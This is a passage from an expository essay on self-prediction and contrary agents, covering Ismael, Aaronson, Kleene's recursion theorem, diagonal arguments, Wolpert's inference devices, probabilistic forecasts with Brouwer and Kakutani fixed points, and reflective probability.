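The remaining option is to reject Prediction, which gives up less than it may seem to. The premise covers every process, including those that use the prediction as an input. Without it, f could still be right about everything that its prediction doesn't affect. The machine's 99 per cent record would also stand, since it covers only cases in which Bob hasn't seen the prediction, so it was never evidence about what he would do after seeing one. Computer scientists reject a similar premise when they prove that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Askell concludes that full information about an agent may not always be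 enough to predict it. She doubts that this should worry anyone much, because the failures occur where the prediction helps to cause the act.

### Why determinism doesn't guarantee a forecaster

Determinism seemed to guarantee that Prediction was true, so anyone who rejects Prediction has to explain why determinism doesn't guarantee it. Ismael starts with what a forecaster inside the world can know. Under determinism, the laws and the total state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later. But however many particular facts a forecaster collects about that state, they don't imply that there is nothing else. Even if the forecaster listed every event up to this moment, the list and Newton's laws wouldn't imply that the box will flash red a fraction of a second from now, because the same events could occur in a world with an extra object whose pull changes the outcome. To derive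 the future, the forecaster would also need the claim that the list is complete, which nobody inside the world could establish.

In special relativity the gap has a definite size, because no influence travels faster than light. An event ten minutes from now could be affected by anything happening within ten light-minutes, or about 180 million kilometres. That range includes the Sun, which is about 150 million kilometres away. A solar flare that erupts just as Caplan's neuroscientists make their announcement could in principle affect the arm within the ten minutes, but no instrument on Earth could have detected the flare in time for the announcement.

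In relativity, if two events are too far apart for light to travel from either one to the other, there is no objective fact about which came first. Ismael therefore rejects the idea that the flare has already happened and the news just hasn't arrived. The missing facts are not fixed in the forecaster's past, which is why Ismael calls information about the total state "information from the future." On her account, Newtonian mechanics satisfies Laplacean determinism, which means that the complete state of the universe fixes its future, but not causal determinism, which would require earlier events to make each later event inevitable.

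This explains why determinism doesn't guarantee a perfect forecaster, but not why the forecaster always fails with the light box. Solar flares and unlisted objects will hardly ever change which bulb lights up. A technician who sees the forecaster's announcement can predict the colour with near certainty, while the forecaster, who may know far more, gets it wrong every time.

The other half of Ismael's explanation is that every route from the forecaster's data to the flash passes through the forecast. As with the inverter, the forecaster would need to know the announcement before working out what to announce. More facts about the past don't help, because they affect the colour only through the announcement. In probability terms, the announcement screens them off, meaning that once somebody knows the announcement, they learn nothing more about the colour from knowing what led to it. The technician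 avoids the problem by taking the announcement as given.

The forecaster fails because the box's response function has no fixed point. The output's dependence on the forecast isn't enough to make the forecast false, since the copier's output also depends on the forecast.

Ismael also considers asking an oracle what reply it is about to give. Any reply would be correct, so every possible reply is a fixed point. The oracle is as free to choose as it was when asked whether its answer would be "yes", but it now has more than two replies to choose from.

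She thinks that "What will I decide?" works in the same way for the person who is deciding. Making a decision always settles what the person decides, but not always what they do. Someone may resolve to get up at six and then stay in bed, so the decision is only partial evidence of what they will do in the morning. A decision to raise a hand in the next second is much better evidence that the hand will go up. In both cases, the person can't find out what they will decide by waiting to see, because there is no decision until they make it.

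Ismael uses this to answer a question from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who asked what distinguishes "I'm going to be sick" from "I'm going to go for a walk". Both are statements about the speaker's future. On Ismael's account, the second expresses an intention because settling on it helps make it true.

### Predictions in a sealed envelope

The arguments about contrary agents concern predictions that the agent receives or can reconstruct. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, objects that these arguments don't rule out one person predicting another. Alice could predict what Bob will do, seal the prediction in an envelope and let him open it after he has acted. She could also send him a cryptographic commitment, a coded message that he can't read until she gives him the key and that she can't change in the meantime. Bob could defy the prediction if Alice told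 him beforehand, but both methods let her keep it from him until he has acted.

Limits on computing power don't stop Alice from predicting Bob either, because she needs only slightly more of it than he has. Aaronson's analogy is that a program running for about n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that runs for n² steps. This matches the case where Lewis and Richardson's predictor finishes first. Scriven had accepted something similar about God, who could know what people will do only by keeping that knowledge from them or by removing their capacity to want to defy it.

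Aaronson thinks that if Alice could do this reliably, Bob's view of himself would probably change as much as if he had known the predictions in advance. This limits what the paradox can contribute to the debate about free will. Ismael argues that people's ability to defy any revealed prediction is compatible with determinism, and that it explains much of why they think they are free and in what sense they are. She prefers this explanation to one by the physicist Seth Lloyd, who argues that people generally have no easier way to find out what they will decide than to deliberate. An easier way wouldn't remove the freedom she has in mind, because a person who simulated their own decision could see the result and do the opposite.

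Her argument answers anyone who fears that determinism would make defiance impossible. But the light box can also defy predictions, so the ability to defy them can't be sufficient for free will. Bob could also keep this ability even if every prediction in Alice's envelopes turned out to be right. People who think freedom requires their choices to be unknowable in advance will need another argument.

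Ismael's point about the total state applies to Alice, since she can't be certain that nothing unexpected will interfere. But Aaronson's objection requires only that she be right nearly all the time, and whether anyone could predict people that well is an empirical question. The results he reviewed were modest. One group had used brain scans to predict which of two buttons a person would press, at least four seconds ahead and with about 60 per cent accuracy. A crude program that Aaronson had written years earlier regularly predicted which of two keys a user would press with about 70 per cent accuracy, by looking for patterns in the user's previous choices.

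Aaronson doesn't find better-than-chance prediction threatening, because advertisers and salespeople already rely on it. He thinks 99 per cent accuracy would be different, especially if the prediction came a minute before the decision. A prediction made only a tenth of a second before might just detect a reflex. He considers it an unsolved scientific question whether the laws of physics would let Alice learn enough about Bob's brain to do this without destroying it.

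## Why knowing its own code does not let a program predict itself

A person may never learn enough about another person's brain to predict them reliably, but a program can have a complete description of itself. Its code and input together determine everything it does, and in 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene showed how a program can work out its own code while it runs. Even with that code, the program may still be unable to work out what it will print.

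### How a program gets its own code

It might seem that no program could contain its own code, since the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. The solution is to store part of the text and compute the rest. This English instruction does the same thing:

Print the next words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the next words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows it will write out the whole instruction, although the quoted part is only half of it.

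Kleene's recursion theorem covers any task A that takes two inputs, the text of a program and some further input w. The theorem states that there is a program R which, given only w, does what A would do if it were given R's text and w. Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, proves it roughly as follows:

1. Write a program F that takes the text of any program M and outputs the text of a new program. The new program first runs M on M's own text, and then performs A on the result together with w.
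2. Run F on its own text, and call the program that comes out R.
3. When R runs, it starts by running F on F's text. By step 2, the result is R's text.
4. R then performs A on its own text and w.

R contains the text of F rather than a copy of itself, and begins its run by reconstructing its own text. If A is "print the text", R prints its own code. Fenner mentions a C program of this kind that is only 80 characters long. If A is "accept w if it matches the text, and otherwise reject it", R recognises its own code.

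Hartley Rogers later proved an equivalent theorem about fixed points. Suppose f is a computable transformation that turns the text of any program into the text of another. Then some program R behaves like f(R), meaning that on every input they either give the same result or both run forever. R obtains its own text, applies f to it, and runs the resulting program on the input R was given.

This kind of fixed point differs from a literal one, f(x) = x, because a program and its transformed version only have to behave alike. For example, a transformation that adds a blank line to the end of every program has no literal fixed point, since it makes every text longer, but every program is a fixed point in the behavioral sense because the blank line doesn't change what the program does.

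Suppose a transformation takes any program that either prints a single bit or runs forever, and adds an instruction to reverse the bit. By Rogers's theorem, some program behaves like its own reversed version. It can't print 0 on any input, because the reversed version would print 1, and it can't print 1 either, so it must run forever on every input. The inverter had a similar fixed point once "undefined" counted as a value, and it was equally useless as a prediction. To predict the bit, a forecaster needs a literal fixed point, which the recursion theorem doesn't provide.

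### A program that contradicts its predictor

Suppose P is a program for predicting other programs. It takes a program's text and an input, and outputs 0 or 1. P is total, which means that it always finishes and gives an answer. If a program halts after printing a bit, P is supposed to output that bit. If a program never halts, P may output either. No total program can do this, and the proof has four steps:

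1. Use the recursion theorem to build a program R that obtains its own text.
2. On any input w, R runs P on R's text and w.
3. Because P is total, this run finishes with a 0 or a 1.
4. R prints the other bit and halts.

R halts on every input, and P is wrong about it every time. The same construction works against any total predictor. This is a diagonal argument, a proof that applies a supposedly complete method to a case built to make the method fail.

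R is a contrary agent that works out the prediction for itself, as Scriven's avoider does. Lewis and Richardson objected that Scriven's predictor and avoider might not both have time to finish. That objection doesn't apply here, because P always finishes and R has no deadline.

The proof depends on P being total. A program that runs any program it is given and then reports the bit is right about every program that halts. If we build R from this predictor, R runs the predictor, which runs R, and so on forever, so the predictor never gives an answer about R, right or wrong. Reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices, avoid the contradiction by answering some questions about programs at random.

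The halting problem is to find a program H that determines, for every program and input, whether the program eventually halts. If H existed, we could use it to build a total predictor. The predictor would first run H to check whether the program halts. If it does, the predictor would run the program and output its bit, and otherwise it would output 0. This predictor would be right about every halting program. The diagonal argument has just ruled out such a predictor, so H can't exist.

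Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, apply the diagonal argument to people who defy predictions about themselves. They also try to derive the same conclusion from the halting problem, but their derivation uses a machine that prints 0 if another machine halts and 1 if it never does. Nobody could build that machine without first solving the halting problem. Their diagonal proof doesn't have this flaw, but they conclude that free will involves something "extra-physical" that computers can't simulate. The proof doesn't support this, because the agent that defies a total predictor is an ordinary program.

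### Running a copy of itself

The most direct way for a program to find out what it will print is to run itself. In one of Fenner's two exercises on this, a program does nothing but run itself on its own input. In the other, a program runs itself on its own input and then gives the opposite answer. Both run forever. If either halted after t steps, those steps would include a complete simulation of the same t-step run, plus at least one step to start it, so t would be at least t + 1, which is impossible.

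The first program would accept whatever answer its copy gave and still gets stuck, so the regress doesn't depend on the program contradicting the result. Any program that must finish a full run of itself before answering needs a running time longer than its own. A faster processor doesn't help, because the number of steps stays the same.

A program can run itself on a different input, as long as the chain of inputs ends. Fenner's example computes factorials. On 0 it outputs 1, and on any other number n it runs itself on n − 1 and multiplies the result by n. Given 5, it makes nested runs on 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, which return 24, 6, 2, 1 and 1, and it outputs 120. A program could also simulate its own first thousand steps, if it keeps running long enough afterwards. But neither method gives the program its output on the current input in advance.

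### Shortcuts through proofs and partial predictions

A program can avoid the regress by reasoning about its code instead of running it. Suppose a program calculates something for a million steps, ignores the result and prints 0. Early in its run, the program could prove that it will print 0 by showing that the calculation finishes and reading the last line of its code.

A program can be built to defeat this shortcut too. Suppose a program C searches all proofs of up to a million symbols for one that proves C prints 0 or one that proves C prints 1. If it finds one, it prints the opposite bit; otherwise it prints 0. Assume the proof system is sound, meaning it proves only true statements. Then C can't find either proof, because its response would make the proven statement false, so it prints 0. An onlooker could turn a complete record of C's run into a proof that C prints 0, but this proof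 must be longer than a million symbols, or C would have found it.

Fenner describes a program that searches, with no length limit, for a proof that it will run forever, and halts if it finds one. If the proof system is sound, there is no such proof, so the program does run forever. The statement "this program runs forever" is then true but unprovable in the system. This proves Gödel's incompleteness theorem for any sound system that can express the statement and whose proofs a computer can check.

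A program may also be able to prove quickly that a proof exists without being able to find that proof quickly. Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* describes a sentence, due to Rohit Parikh, which states that it has no proof of fewer than n symbols. If the sentence had no proof, it would be true, and we could prove it by checking every candidate proof of fewer than n symbols. So it must have a proof. This argument is short even if n is enormous, but in a consistent system any proof of the sentence itself has at least n symbols. The system can't in general infer "this is true" from "this is provable", a restriction that Löb's theorem makes precise.

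Another shortcut is to predict only some feature of the output. R, the program that contradicts P, always halts and prints a single bit. Anyone who can prove that P is total can prove this from R's text, because R contradicts only predictions about which bit it will print.

However, by Rice's theorem, which Yanofsky derives from the recursion theorem, no program can always tell whether a program's input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Even a loose estimate can be impossible to compute. Fenner considers programs that accept only finitely many strings, and supposes that a program that halts on every input could give an upper bound on how many strings each one accepts. We could then build a program that computes its own bound, n, and accepts exactly the strings of n or fewer characters. There is at least one string of each length from 0 to n, so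 the program accepts at least n + 1 strings, more than the bound allows.

A program might also look for a shorter program that behaves the same way and study that instead. This can work in particular cases, but Fenner proves that no program can find the shortest equivalent of every program. If one could, we could use it to list infinitely many programs, each the shortest with its behaviour. A program R could then go through the list until it found a program longer than R, and run it. R would behave the same way as that program but be shorter, so that program couldn't have been the shortest.

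### Decisions with a deadline

Earlier, R had no deadline. *A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) considers "deciders", systems that take in a problem and answer yes or no by a deadline, and uses a result about them to explain why people feel that their choices are open. If a decider hasn't answered by the deadline, its silence counts as no, so every decider has an answer. A predictor can always find that answer by simulating the decider up to the deadline. The question is how long the simulation takes.

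We can number the deciders and use the same numbers as problems. Suppose a general method could work out any decider's answer within the time T that the decider itself has. We could then build a decider g that takes a number k, uses the method to work out how decider k answers problem k, and gives the opposite answer. Apart from small overheads, g also finishes within T, so it has a number of its own. When g receives that number, it has to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. So any general method must take longer than T for some decisions.

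Lloyd takes this argument from 1965 work by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, who also showed that a computer can calculate g's answers in time of order T². If the deciders have a thousand steps, a machine with roughly a million steps can contradict all of them, so it can also predict all of them.

Lloyd concludes that it is more efficient to be oneself than to simulate oneself. He accepts that some decisions are predictable, but he also writes that anyone who wants to know a decision must put in at least as much effort as the decider did. His proof doesn't show this. The program that calculates for a million steps and prints 0 regardless is a counterexample, and Lloyd provides a human one. For years he would study the menu at a Santa Fe restaurant at length, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the same half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew what he would order.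 *Some considerations on Determinism and Free Will* (2019) goes further and describes complex deterministic systems as totally blind to their own future choices, which the proof doesn't support either.

The test in Lloyd's title consists of four questions that a decider asks itself:

- Am I a decider?
- Do I make decisions by a process that a computer could in principle simulate?
- Can I model my own behaviour and that of other deciders, at least partially?
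- Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

If the answers are yes, yes, yes and no, Lloyd expects the decider to believe that it has free will. The test is about that belief, and he doesn't think passing it requires consciousness. A thermostat fails because it is too simple to model itself. He thinks a phone's operating system meets the criteria, since it has to keep track of its own memory use and must run its algorithms to find out what they will decide. He also claims anyone who answers yes to all four questions is lying. That follows only if the fourth question is about every decision, since a person who always orders the same lunch may well be able to predict that choice.

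### A complete table of one's own responses

These diagonal arguments have a common structure, which F. William Lawvere identified in 1969 using a branch of mathematics called category theory. Yanofsky restates his theorem in terms of sets and functions. Suppose three programs each print a bit after receiving the text of any of the three:

| Program | Given A | Given B | Given C |
|---|---|---|---|
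| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right is 1, 1, 0. If we flip each bit, we get 0, 0, 1. No program in the table has this row, because it differs from A's row in the first bit, from B's in the second and from C's in the third. However many programs we add, we can find a missing row in the same way.

Lawvere's theorem replaces the reversal with any transformation of the outputs. Call the transformation α, and suppose that applying it to every entry on the diagonal produces a row that is already in the table. Let D be the program with that row, and let y be what D prints when it receives its own text. Since y is the diagonal entry in D's row, and we made that row by applying α to the diagonal, y = α(y). So y is a fixed point of α. If a table is complete, meaning it contains every row we can make this way, then every transformation of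 the outputs has a fixed point. Reversing a bit has no fixed point, so no table of bits is complete.

This applies to any system meant to keep a complete table of its own responses. If the system can look up an entry and print the opposite bit, it has a way of responding that isn't in the table.

Adding "don't know" as a third answer doesn't make the table complete. The transformation that changes 1 to 0, and changes both 0 and "don't know" to 1, still has no fixed point. Yanofsky uses this transformation to analyse the sentence "this sentence is false or meaningless". "Don't know" differs from the "undefined" of a circuit because it is an output that another program can read and react to. If the table covers all programs and leaves an entry blank wherever a program runs forever, it contains every row that a computer can make from the diagonal, and reversal has a fixed point, which is the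 blank. Applying Lawvere's result to the behaviour of whole programs instead of single bits also gives the recursion theorem.

### Physical devices that answer questions

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) extends the diagonal argument to physical devices of any kind. An inference device has a setup and a conclusion, which is either yes or no. For example, a scientist might program a computer at ten o'clock and conclude at eleven whether the sky will be cloudy at noon. Both the setup and the conclusion are part of the history of the universe that the scientist is trying to predict. The device infers a quantity if, for every value the quantity could have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "does it have this value?". This definition is generous because it includes devices that are right by accident.

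No device can infer everything, because no device can infer its own conclusion. No setup guarantees a correct answer to "will your conclusion be no?", which is nearly the same question that Ismael's oracle could not answer.

Wolpert also shows how to ask the question without directly mentioning the computer's answer. In a classical, deterministic universe, take all the states the world could be in at noon if the computer displays "yes" at eleven. Then ask the computer whether the world will be outside that set at noon. If it displays "yes", it is wrong, because the world will be inside the set. If it displays "no", it is also wrong, because different states never evolve into the same one in classical mechanics, so the world will be outside the set. Neither unlimited computing power nor faster-than-light signals would help. Even giving the computer the correct answer in advance wouldn't help,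 because the correct answer is whichever one it doesn't display.

Wolpert (2017) argues in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* that adding more demons does not remove this limit. If Laplace built a second demon to answer the question the first could not, then a third, and finally an overseer to choose between them, the whole team would still give a single conclusion. It would therefore be one device, and there would be a question it could not answer either.

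Wolpert's second theorem is that two independent devices can't both infer each other. Devices are independent if any setup of one is possible alongside any setup of the other. Suppose we ask Bob whether Alice will answer yes, and ask Alice whether Bob will answer no. Bob is right only if his answer matches hers, and Alice is right only if her answer is the opposite of his. Although each question is about the other person, together they form an inverter, so Bob and Alice can't both be right. In any group of independent devices, at most one can infer all the others.

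These theorems still allow ordinary events to be predicted. Wolpert proves that for any one quantity there is some device that can infer it. He also rejects an earlier claim that a prediction can't account for the effect of somebody learning it, pointing out that engineers routinely do this in adaptive control. His first theorem refutes Laplace only if the intellect Laplace imagined is part of the universe it predicts.

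### A claim from July 2026

*Fixed Points, a Predictor-Impossibility Theorem, and Applications* (Altman, preprint, 9 July 2026) claims to draw a much larger conclusion from the diagonal argument. It sets up a numbered list of machines. Each machine accepts or rejects strings of 0s and 1s of one fixed length, which is 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 for the first four machines. The predictor has to identify all the strings that a machine rejects, unless the machine accepts none, in which case the correct prediction is the empty set.

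Suppose a computable method produces a correct predictor for every machine. Alter each predictor so that it also accepts the string of all 0s. By the recursion theorem, some machine behaves like the altered version of its own predictor. This machine accepts the string of all 0s, so its predictor should accept exactly the strings that the machine rejects. But the machine behaves like its predictor on every other string, which is a contradiction.

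Altman's proof is essentially the classical one, except that the program copies the prediction instead of reversing it, and the reversal is part of what the predictor is supposed to predict. The extra string is needed because, without it, a machine that accepted nothing would agree with its predictor.

Altman's definitions don't support the result, however. They require every machine to halt on every string of its assigned length. There are finitely many of these strings, so a predictor can run the machine on all of them and see which ones it rejects. This takes 16 runs for the second machine. It would take 2^65,536 for the fourth, which is infeasible, but Altman's definition of a predictor has no time limit, so this is still a correct method of prediction.

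The proof reaches the opposite conclusion because it also assumes that the list is an "acceptable numbering", which lets it use the recursion theorem. An acceptable numbering has to include programs that never halt, so a list of machines that all halt cannot be one. The recursion theorem therefore doesn't apply unless we drop the requirement that the machines halt, and that leaves something close to the classical theorem.

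Altman then uses the result to argue that P differs from NP, which is a major open question in computer science. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Altman defines a problem called MIS, which asks whether a list of strings contains at least one that the relevant predictor should accept. He argues that MIS is not in P, because a fast program for it would provide the impossible predictors, and that it is in NP, because a computer can check solutions quickly.

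But the first half of this argument doesn't depend on the program being fast. A slow program for MIS would also provide the predictors, so the argument would show that no program can solve MIS. Yet a computer can solve any problem in NP by trying every possible solution. The two halves therefore contradict each other, and the preprint doesn't show that P differs from NP. It mentions no journal or peer review.

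### Predicting one program at a time

The classical theorem shows that every total predictor gets some program wrong, but it doesn't show that they all get the same program wrong. Suppose a program R does the opposite of what a predictor P predicts. A second predictor can run P on R and reverse the result, so it is always right about R. We could then build another program that the second predictor gets wrong.

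If a program prints a single bit, one of the two constant machines, Always-0 or Always-1, predicts it correctly. For any finite collection of such programs, a machine that stores a list of the correct answers predicts them all. These trivial predictors don't provide a way to find the answers, but they show that for every halting program, some machine predicts its output correctly.

*Every Mirror Has a Blind Spot* makes the stronger claim that, for a typical self-modeling system with n possible outputs, an average share of ((n − 1)/n)^n of inputs will defeat any self-model, however powerful. This is the share of functions without a fixed point, so it is only an average over randomly chosen response functions. The summary also treats 1/4, the share for two outputs, as a minimum for any system with finitely many outputs. This is wrong because a system that ignores predictions about itself has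 no inputs that defeat a self-model.

Changing R's last instruction can also make it predictable. If R prints P's answer instead of reversing it, then P is right about R on every input, whatever total program P is. R still obtains its own code and runs a predictor on itself, but it now responds like the copier.

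## Predictions given as probabilities

An inverter falsifies both "you will act" and "you won't act", but a forecaster can also announce a probability. Suppose an agent hears "you will act with probability p", where p can be any number from 0 to 1. Its response function now maps p to f(p), the probability that the agent acts after hearing the forecast. The forecast is correct if f(p) = p, and this equation can have a solution even for an agent that falsifies the forecasts p = 0 and p = 1.

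### Why a response without jumps has a fixed point

Suppose f is continuous, which means roughly that it has no jumps. Let h(p) = f(p) − p, the amount by which the response exceeds the forecast. Since f(p) is always between 0 and 1, h(0) is at least 0 and h(1) is at most 0. If h is zero at either end, that end is a fixed point. Otherwise h starts above zero and finishes below it, so by the intermediate value theorem it equals zero somewhere in between, and at that point f(p) = p.

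This is the two-act case of Brouwer's theorem, which says that a continuous function from a set to itself has a fixed point if the set is a non-empty, closed, bounded and convex subset of a finite-dimensional space. (A convex set contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.) With three options, a forecast is three probabilities that add up to 1, and the set of all such forecasts is a triangle. The three-lamp machine that changes red to amber, amber to green and green to red has no fixed point among flat predictions. But if it moves probabilities round the same cycle, a forecast of 1/3 for each colour stays unchanged.

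The theorem fails without these conditions:

- **Closed:** if the forecaster can announce any probability below 1 but not 1 itself, f(p) = (p + 1)/2 has no fixed point, because it moves every forecast halfway towards the excluded value.
- **Bounded:** on the set of all numbers, adding 1 has no fixed point.
- **Convex:** the two flat predictions, 0 and 1, have a gap between them, and the inverter has no fixed point there.
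- **From the set to itself:** adding 1/2 to every probability leaves none unchanged, but it turns some of them into numbers above 1.
- **Continuous:** an agent that switches abruptly from acting to not acting can jump over the point where its response would have matched the forecast.

Continuity also requires the agent to be able to act at random. A deterministic agent either certainly acts or certainly doesn't after each forecast, so its response function f takes only the values 0 and 1. A continuous function can't get from 0 to 1 without passing through the values in between, so f has a jump if the agent's act depends on the forecast.

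With two options, a forecaster who knows f can find a fixed point by repeatedly halving the interval and keeping a half where h changes sign. Ten rounds leave an interval 1/1,024 wide. With many options, no known method is always fast. According to *Every Mirror Has a Blind Spot*, the general problem is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in PPAD, a large class of searches for something certain to exist.

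### A contrary agent with a smooth response

Suppose an agent told that it will act with probability p acts with probability

f(p) = 1/(1 + e^(k(p − 1/2))),

where k is a positive number that measures how strongly the agent reacts against forecasts. With k = 20, it nearly always defies flat predictions. Told that it will certainly act, it does so about once in 22,000 times, and told that it certainly won't, it fails to act equally rarely. But a forecast of 1/2 makes the exponent zero, so f(1/2) = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 for every k. There is no other fixed point, because f(p) falls as p rises.

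The slope of f at p is −k · f(p) · (1 − f(p)), which is −k/4 at the fixed point 1/2. Suppose the forecaster always announces the probability with which the agent last acted. In practice, the forecaster would have to estimate each probability from many trials. With k = 2, the slope is −1/2 at the fixed point and no steeper anywhere else, so the announcements converge to 1/2 from any starting value. Starting from 0.9, they run 0.9, 0.31, 0.59, 0.45, 0.52, 0.49. With k = 20, the slope at the fixed point is −5, so the fixed point is repelling. Starting from 0.51, the announcements run 0.51, 0.45, 0.73, 0.01, 0.9999, 0.00005, and then keep swinging between near 0 and near 1.

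Announcing 1/2 would still be correct, and the forecaster can reach it by adjusting the announcement in smaller steps, as with the student who overreacted. If each new announcement moves only a tenth of the way from the last one towards the response it produced, the slope for k = 20 is always between 0.4 and 0.9, and the announcements settle on 1/2 from any starting point.

As k grows, the curve approaches a sharp threshold. Bob, the rebel in Askell's example, has such a threshold at 1/2. He acts if the forecast is below 1/2 and doesn't act otherwise. His response function takes only the values 0 and 1, so only 0 or 1 could be a fixed point. But f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0, so Bob has no fixed point even if the researchers can announce any probability.

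### Does physics rule out Bob?

Ege Erdil, who wrote *Fixed points and free will* after hearing Caplan's challenge, uses Brouwer's theorem to propose a test of libertarianism about free will, the view that people have free will and that determinism would rule it out. Erdil argues that libertarians must expect a free person to be able to defy any forecast, including a probabilistic one. For example, a person choosing between 0 and 1 could pick 1 if the forecast gives 0 at least a 75 per cent chance, and otherwise pick 0. No forecast is correct for this person, and a basic statistical test would soon show that.

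But this strategy requires a discontinuous response, which Erdil thinks physics may not allow. Textbooks often treat a transistor as an on-off switch, but its resistance varies continuously with the voltage on its gate. In quantum mechanics, a small change to a system's initial state changes the probabilities of later measurement results only slightly. A quantum computer that received its forecast as a quantum state would therefore have a continuous response function, and at least one forecast would be correct. Erdil argues that if people are like this too, they can't defy every forecast, and libertarians are wrong about them.

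A continuous response can still be very steep. If k = 1,000 in the formula above, the agent acts with probability 0.99995 when the forecast is 0.49 and with probability 0.00005 when it is 0.51. Even a forecast of 0.501 lowers the probability to about 0.27. A person could therefore obey continuous physics and still defy almost every forecast that anyone managed to give them. Erdil accepts that the absence of a fixed point wouldn't prove that anyone had free will, and the steep curve shows that the presence of one wouldn't settle much about free will either.

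Readers raised two further objections. One was that a finite machine can't take in a probability, because a number such as 1/3 has infinitely many digits and the machine has to act after reading finitely many of them. For strings of digits, continuity means that the machine can produce each part of its output after reading a finite part of its input. Every machine that reads digits and answers meets this condition, but it doesn't guarantee a fixed point, because there are gaps everywhere between the strings. For example, a version of Bob could read only the first binary digit after the point and act if it is 0. Swapping all the 0s and 1s is also continuous in this sense, but it changes every string. The number 1/2 can be written in binary as 0.1000… or 0.0111…, and the swap turns each of these strings into the other, so the string changes even though the number stays the same.

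Erdil concedes that the argument fails for a true finite machine, but replies that physical devices don't read digits perfectly. A real forecast reaches the agent with some measurement error, and a continuous response with a little noise still has an "almost fixed point", where forecast and response nearly agree. A digital machine that can toss coins may also come close to a fixed point. If it reads ten binary digits of the forecast and then follows the formula with k = 2, ignoring the remaining digits changes its response by at most 1/2,048.

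The other objection was that a correct probability may be no help in predicting which act will occur. If an agent decides by tossing a fair coin, 1/2 is a fixed point, but a forecaster who has to name the act will be right only half the time. If the correct forecast is instead 70 per cent for one act and 30 per cent for the other, a forecaster who names acts at random in those proportions will be right with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Always naming the likelier act would raise this to 0.7, but at 50/50 no method does better than chance.

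Erdil answers that a 50/50 forecast can still be false. If the agent always goes left after hearing it, twenty trials are enough to reject the forecast, because a fair coin would give that result about once in a million. This is right, but one reader expected Caplan to object that Erdil had substituted a different thought experiment.

How informative a fixed point is about the act depends on how high a forecast must be before the agent starts to rebel. If k = 20 and we replace 1/2 in the formula with 0.9, the agent mostly tolerates forecasts until they approach 90 per cent. The fixed point is then about 0.82, and a forecaster who announces it and bets on the act will win more than four times in five.

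### Filling in the jump

Kakutani's theorem replaces continuity with a condition that a threshold can meet. Instead of assigning one response to each forecast, the function assigns a set of permitted responses, F(p). A fixed point is a forecast that belongs to its own set. The theorem guarantees one if the forecasts form a set of the kind that Brouwer's theorem requires and F meets three conditions:

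1. F(p) is never empty.
2. F(p) is always convex, so if it contains two responses it also contains everything between them.
3. F has a closed graph. If a sequence of forecasts approaches p, and permitted responses to them approach some value, then that value is a permitted response to p.

Suppose a modified Bob must act if p is below 1/2 and must not act if p is above 1/2. The response is 1 for forecasts just below 1/2 and 0 for forecasts just above it, so a closed graph requires F(1/2) to contain both 0 and 1. Convexity then requires F(1/2) to contain every probability between them, including 1/2, so 1/2 is a fixed point. On a graph of the response function, a vertical line fills the jump at 1/2 and crosses the diagonal where response equals forecast.

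If F(1/2) contained only 0 and 1, it wouldn't be convex and there would be no fixed point. The original Bob always refuses at exactly 1/2, so his response function doesn't have a closed graph and Kakutani's theorem doesn't make him predictable. The theorem helps only when something other than Bob decides what happens at the threshold. Two constructions arrange this by limiting what the contrary party can learn about its own probability.

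### Sentences about their own probability

One construction concerns sentences instead of agents. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for all its own sentences, because it could then express "this sentence is not true". Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a partial way round this limit, in which the language contains a symbol for P, a function that assigns probabilities to all its sentences. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, contains an excerpt of their result.

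*Walkthrough of Definability of Truth* explains why P can't describe itself exactly. Suppose P assigned probability 1 to every true statement comparing one of its own values with a fraction, and probability 0 to every false one. Let G be the sentence "P assigns G a probability below 1". If P(G) is below 1, then G is true, so P(G) should be 1. If P(G) is 1, then G is false, so P(G) should be 0. Both cases lead to a contradiction.

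The 2013 result therefore requires only that, if P(φ) lies strictly between two fractions a and b, P assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(φ) lies strictly between them. This requirement does not cover statements that compare P(φ) with its exact value.

Let G be the statement "P assigns G a probability below 0.3". If P(G) were above 0.3, P would have to assign probability 1 to the statement that P(G) is above 0.3. That statement contradicts G, so P(G) would be 0. If P(G) were below 0.3, P would have to assign probability 1 to the statement that P(G) is below 0.3. That statement is G itself, so P(G) would be 1. This leaves exactly 0.3, which causes no contradiction. P assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(G) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but only 0.3 to the statement that P(G) lies below 0.3.

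The existence proof applies Kakutani's theorem to the set of all coherent probability functions, meaning those that respect logic and agree with the chosen axioms. The proof maps each function to the set of functions that describe it correctly in the weaker sense. The second set is never empty, because we can always interpret the symbol P as referring to the function being described. A fixed point of this map is a function that correctly describes itself.

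The proof shows that a function P that describes itself in this way exists, but it doesn't give a way to calculate P. The walkthrough also reports that P can't assign probability 1 to the general statement that it describes itself correctly, because this leads to a contradiction. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* gives the stronger result that P can't assign any positive probability to the combination of its own coherence and an internal version of the self-description rule. This blocked a plan to build a system that would become better at reasoning about itself by repeatedly conditioning on that combination.

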